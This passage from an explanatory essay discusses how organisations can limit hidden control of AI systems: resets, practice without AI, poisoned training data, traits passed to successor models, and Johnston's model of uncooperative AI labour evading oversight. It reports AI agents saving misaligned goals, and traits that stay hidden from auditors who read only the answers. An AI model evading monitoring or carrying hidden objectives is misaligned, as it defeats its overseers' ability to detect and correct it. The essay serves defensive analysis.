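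An organization can replace an AI more easily if its staff regularly practice working without it. In December 2015, hackers cut off power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine, and engineers restored it within hours, largely because crews could still switch the equipment by hand. British banks already have to test whether they could stay within their impact tolerances during a severe disruption. In the purchasing office, staff would get regular practice from the holdout.

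American bank regulators have long recommended that employees in sensitive posts take at least two consecutive weeks off each year. Many frauds need the perpetrator's constant attention, and a colleague who takes over the work may notice something odd. An engineer who maintains a ranking model could take the same kind of leave, with no remote access.

Hidden control is worth less when decisions can be reversed. If the office awards one-year contracts instead of five-year ones, A earns less from each unfair award and the office can correct it sooner.

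Finally, the people who run a system shouldn't be the ones who measure it, as the operators at Natanz found when their readings came from the attackers. Bowers and colleagues discuss a similar problem with cloud companies, which could save money by quietly giving customers worse service than they paid for. They recommend spot checks at unpredictable times, ideally ones that look like ordinary requests.

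### When the clean copy isn't clean

All the resets discussed so far remove the attacker completely. But the office's bribed engineer may still have his job after the model is replaced. A doesn't need to pay him another $500,000 and could threaten to expose him instead. If the poisoned bids are still in the training data, the engineer doesn't have to do anything, because retraining will restore the tilt. A's cost is then close to zero, and resets can't make A give up, however frequent they are. The office would have to replace the data and the people with access to it, as well as the model.

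A successor might also inherit an aim from training data that never mentions it. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to prefer owls and had it write number sequences. They discarded any output that contained words, then trained a fresh copy of the original model on the numbers. That copy wrote the numbers for the next one, and so on for ten generations. When asked to choose an animal, the original model never mentioned owls in 300 answers. The first generation of successors mentioned them 55.6% of the time and the tenth 21.1%, so each generation did so only about 10% less often than the one before, on average.

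When the researchers removed the model's default instructions, the tenth generation stopped mentioning owls. A measurement of its internal activity still showed the trait on every question, so an auditor who read only the answers could have concluded that the trait was gone.

This is still weak evidence that real successors would inherit a hidden objective. Vo and colleagues picked two of their three starting models because they produced plenty of usable data, and a liking for owls is barely an objective. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) found that this kind of transmission disappears when developers retrain all of a model's weights instead of a small add-on, and generally disappears when the instructions used in testing differ from those used in training. Earlier experiments mostly failed to pass traits between unrelated models, which is a reason to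 get the successor from a different developer.

According to *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents* (2026), an agent that keeps notes can save a misaligned goal that it can't yet act on. Its successor then treats the saved goal as its own earlier work and trusts it.

### Dependence raises the price of a reset

*FlipDyn in Graphs* points out that work on FlipIt has mostly treated the contested system as static. But as an office comes to depend on its AI, each reset disrupts more work. The table returns to the case where neither player can see when the other moves. It shows what happens as the defender's cost rises while the attacker's stays at ten days.

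| Cost of a reset (days of control) | Defender resets every | Attacker moves every | Attacker's share of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 days | 200 days | 5% |
| 5 | 20 days | 40 days | 25% |
| 10 | 20 days | 20 days | 50% |
| 20 | 80 days | 40 days | 75% |

At first the defender's schedule doesn't change, so a manager who checked only whether resets happened on time would see nothing wrong. The attacker's share still rises, because he can attack more often before the defender would benefit from resetting faster. Once a reset takes more resources from the defender than an attack takes from the attacker, the defender starts to give up.

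### When AI builds the next AI

The difficulty is greater inside an AI company, where AI systems increasingly help build and check their own replacements. David Johnston modelled the resulting race between oversight and capability for EleutherAI, a research group. His model divides the AI labour that goes into making new AI into cooperative work, which helps people oversee and correct future systems, and uncooperative work, which makes that harder. Each kind of work tends to produce more of the same, and cooperative work also produces some uncooperative work by accident.

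A simplified version shows how this plays out after AI has taken over nearly all the work. Let u be the uncooperative share, k the fraction of cooperative work that accidentally turns out uncooperative, and O the fraction of uncooperative work that oversight catches and fixes. Before any fixes, the next generation's uncooperative share is k(1 − u) + u. The share stops changing when what remains after the fixes equals u, which gives

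u / (1 − u) = k(1 − O) / O

Johnston's central estimates for today are 5% for u, 6.2% for k and 28% for O. If k and O stayed at those values, u would rise to about 14% as AI did more of the work, because human developers now do most of it and dilute the uncooperative pool. In the full model, uncooperative AI also develops ways to evade monitoring, and the final state has an O of about 19% and a u of about 25%. Johnston treats anything above 10% as high risk.

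| Change to the central estimate | Uncooperative share in the long run |
|---|---|
| None | About 25% |
| Three times as much monitoring | Below 10% |
| Known problems fixed six times as fast | Below 10%, but never much below 8% at any speed |
| Half as much accidental production | About 10% or less |
| Faster replacement of old models | Still about 25%, but reached sooner |

The last row contradicts the advice from FlipIt. Frequent replacement doesn't help in this model because the existing mix of AI labour builds each replacement. A reset would help if it broke that chain. EleutherAI's *When AI builds AI, will we maintain control?* suggests something similar, which is to use older, better-proven AI systems to develop new ones. It also recommends archiving old models along with the tests used on them, so that auditors can re-examine the models with better tools. If newer tests stop finding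 new problems in an old model, developers have some reason to treat it as clean.

The 25% deserves little confidence. Johnston starts from an observed misbehaviour rate of 2.5%, based on OpenAI's monitoring of ChatGPT and Google DeepMind's simulated audits, and doubles it, assuming developers see half of what happens. The model also assumes all misbehaviour can spread to successors, which isn't true today. If only a tenth of it spreads, the uncooperative share ends up around 1.5%. In the other direction, *Can we build an early warning system for loss of control* reports that making uncooperative work just 3–4% better at reproducing itself leads to a complete takeover, and for this reason puts little weight on the model's predictions.

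Measuring misbehaviour helps only partly. Johnston drew many combinations of plausible values, and the uncooperative share stayed below 10% in 35% of them. Among combinations where observed misbehaviour was no higher than today's when AI labour came to match human labour, it stayed below 10% in 60%. But for every good path, there was a bad one whose observed misbehaviour stayed within two percentage points of the good path's indefinitely.

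### Paying for protection

Johnston's model assumes that oversight never blocks good work by mistake, so it can't be used to estimate how much good work extra control would block. FlipIt includes the cost of resets but assumes that there is always an attacker. Most purchasing offices presumably have no bribed engineer, so every reset there wastes money.

Suppose each reset costs the office $100,000. At one every ten weeks, that is $520,000 a year. The tilt costs B's owners about $2.6 million a year in lost profit, if they make the same 10% as A. Resets that prevent the tilt are worthwhile if the chance that someone would otherwise tilt the model is above 20%. At a 1% chance, resets would cost twenty times as much as they save, and the office would do better to move its existing updates to unpredictable dates and keep a small holdout.

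An AI company that builds new systems with older models could lose months of progress, including any medicines or safety research the newer models would have produced. That is easier to justify for the few systems that train and monitor other AIs than for a chatbot that helps people write emails.

Hospitals have a harder choice, because rehearsing without AI can harm patients. If AI helps doctors find precancerous growths, some patients examined without it will be worse off, even if the practice maintains skills that doctors need to treat later patients. Where the work allows it, staff can decide first and then consult the AI. This takes more time, but every patient still gets the benefit of the AI's help.
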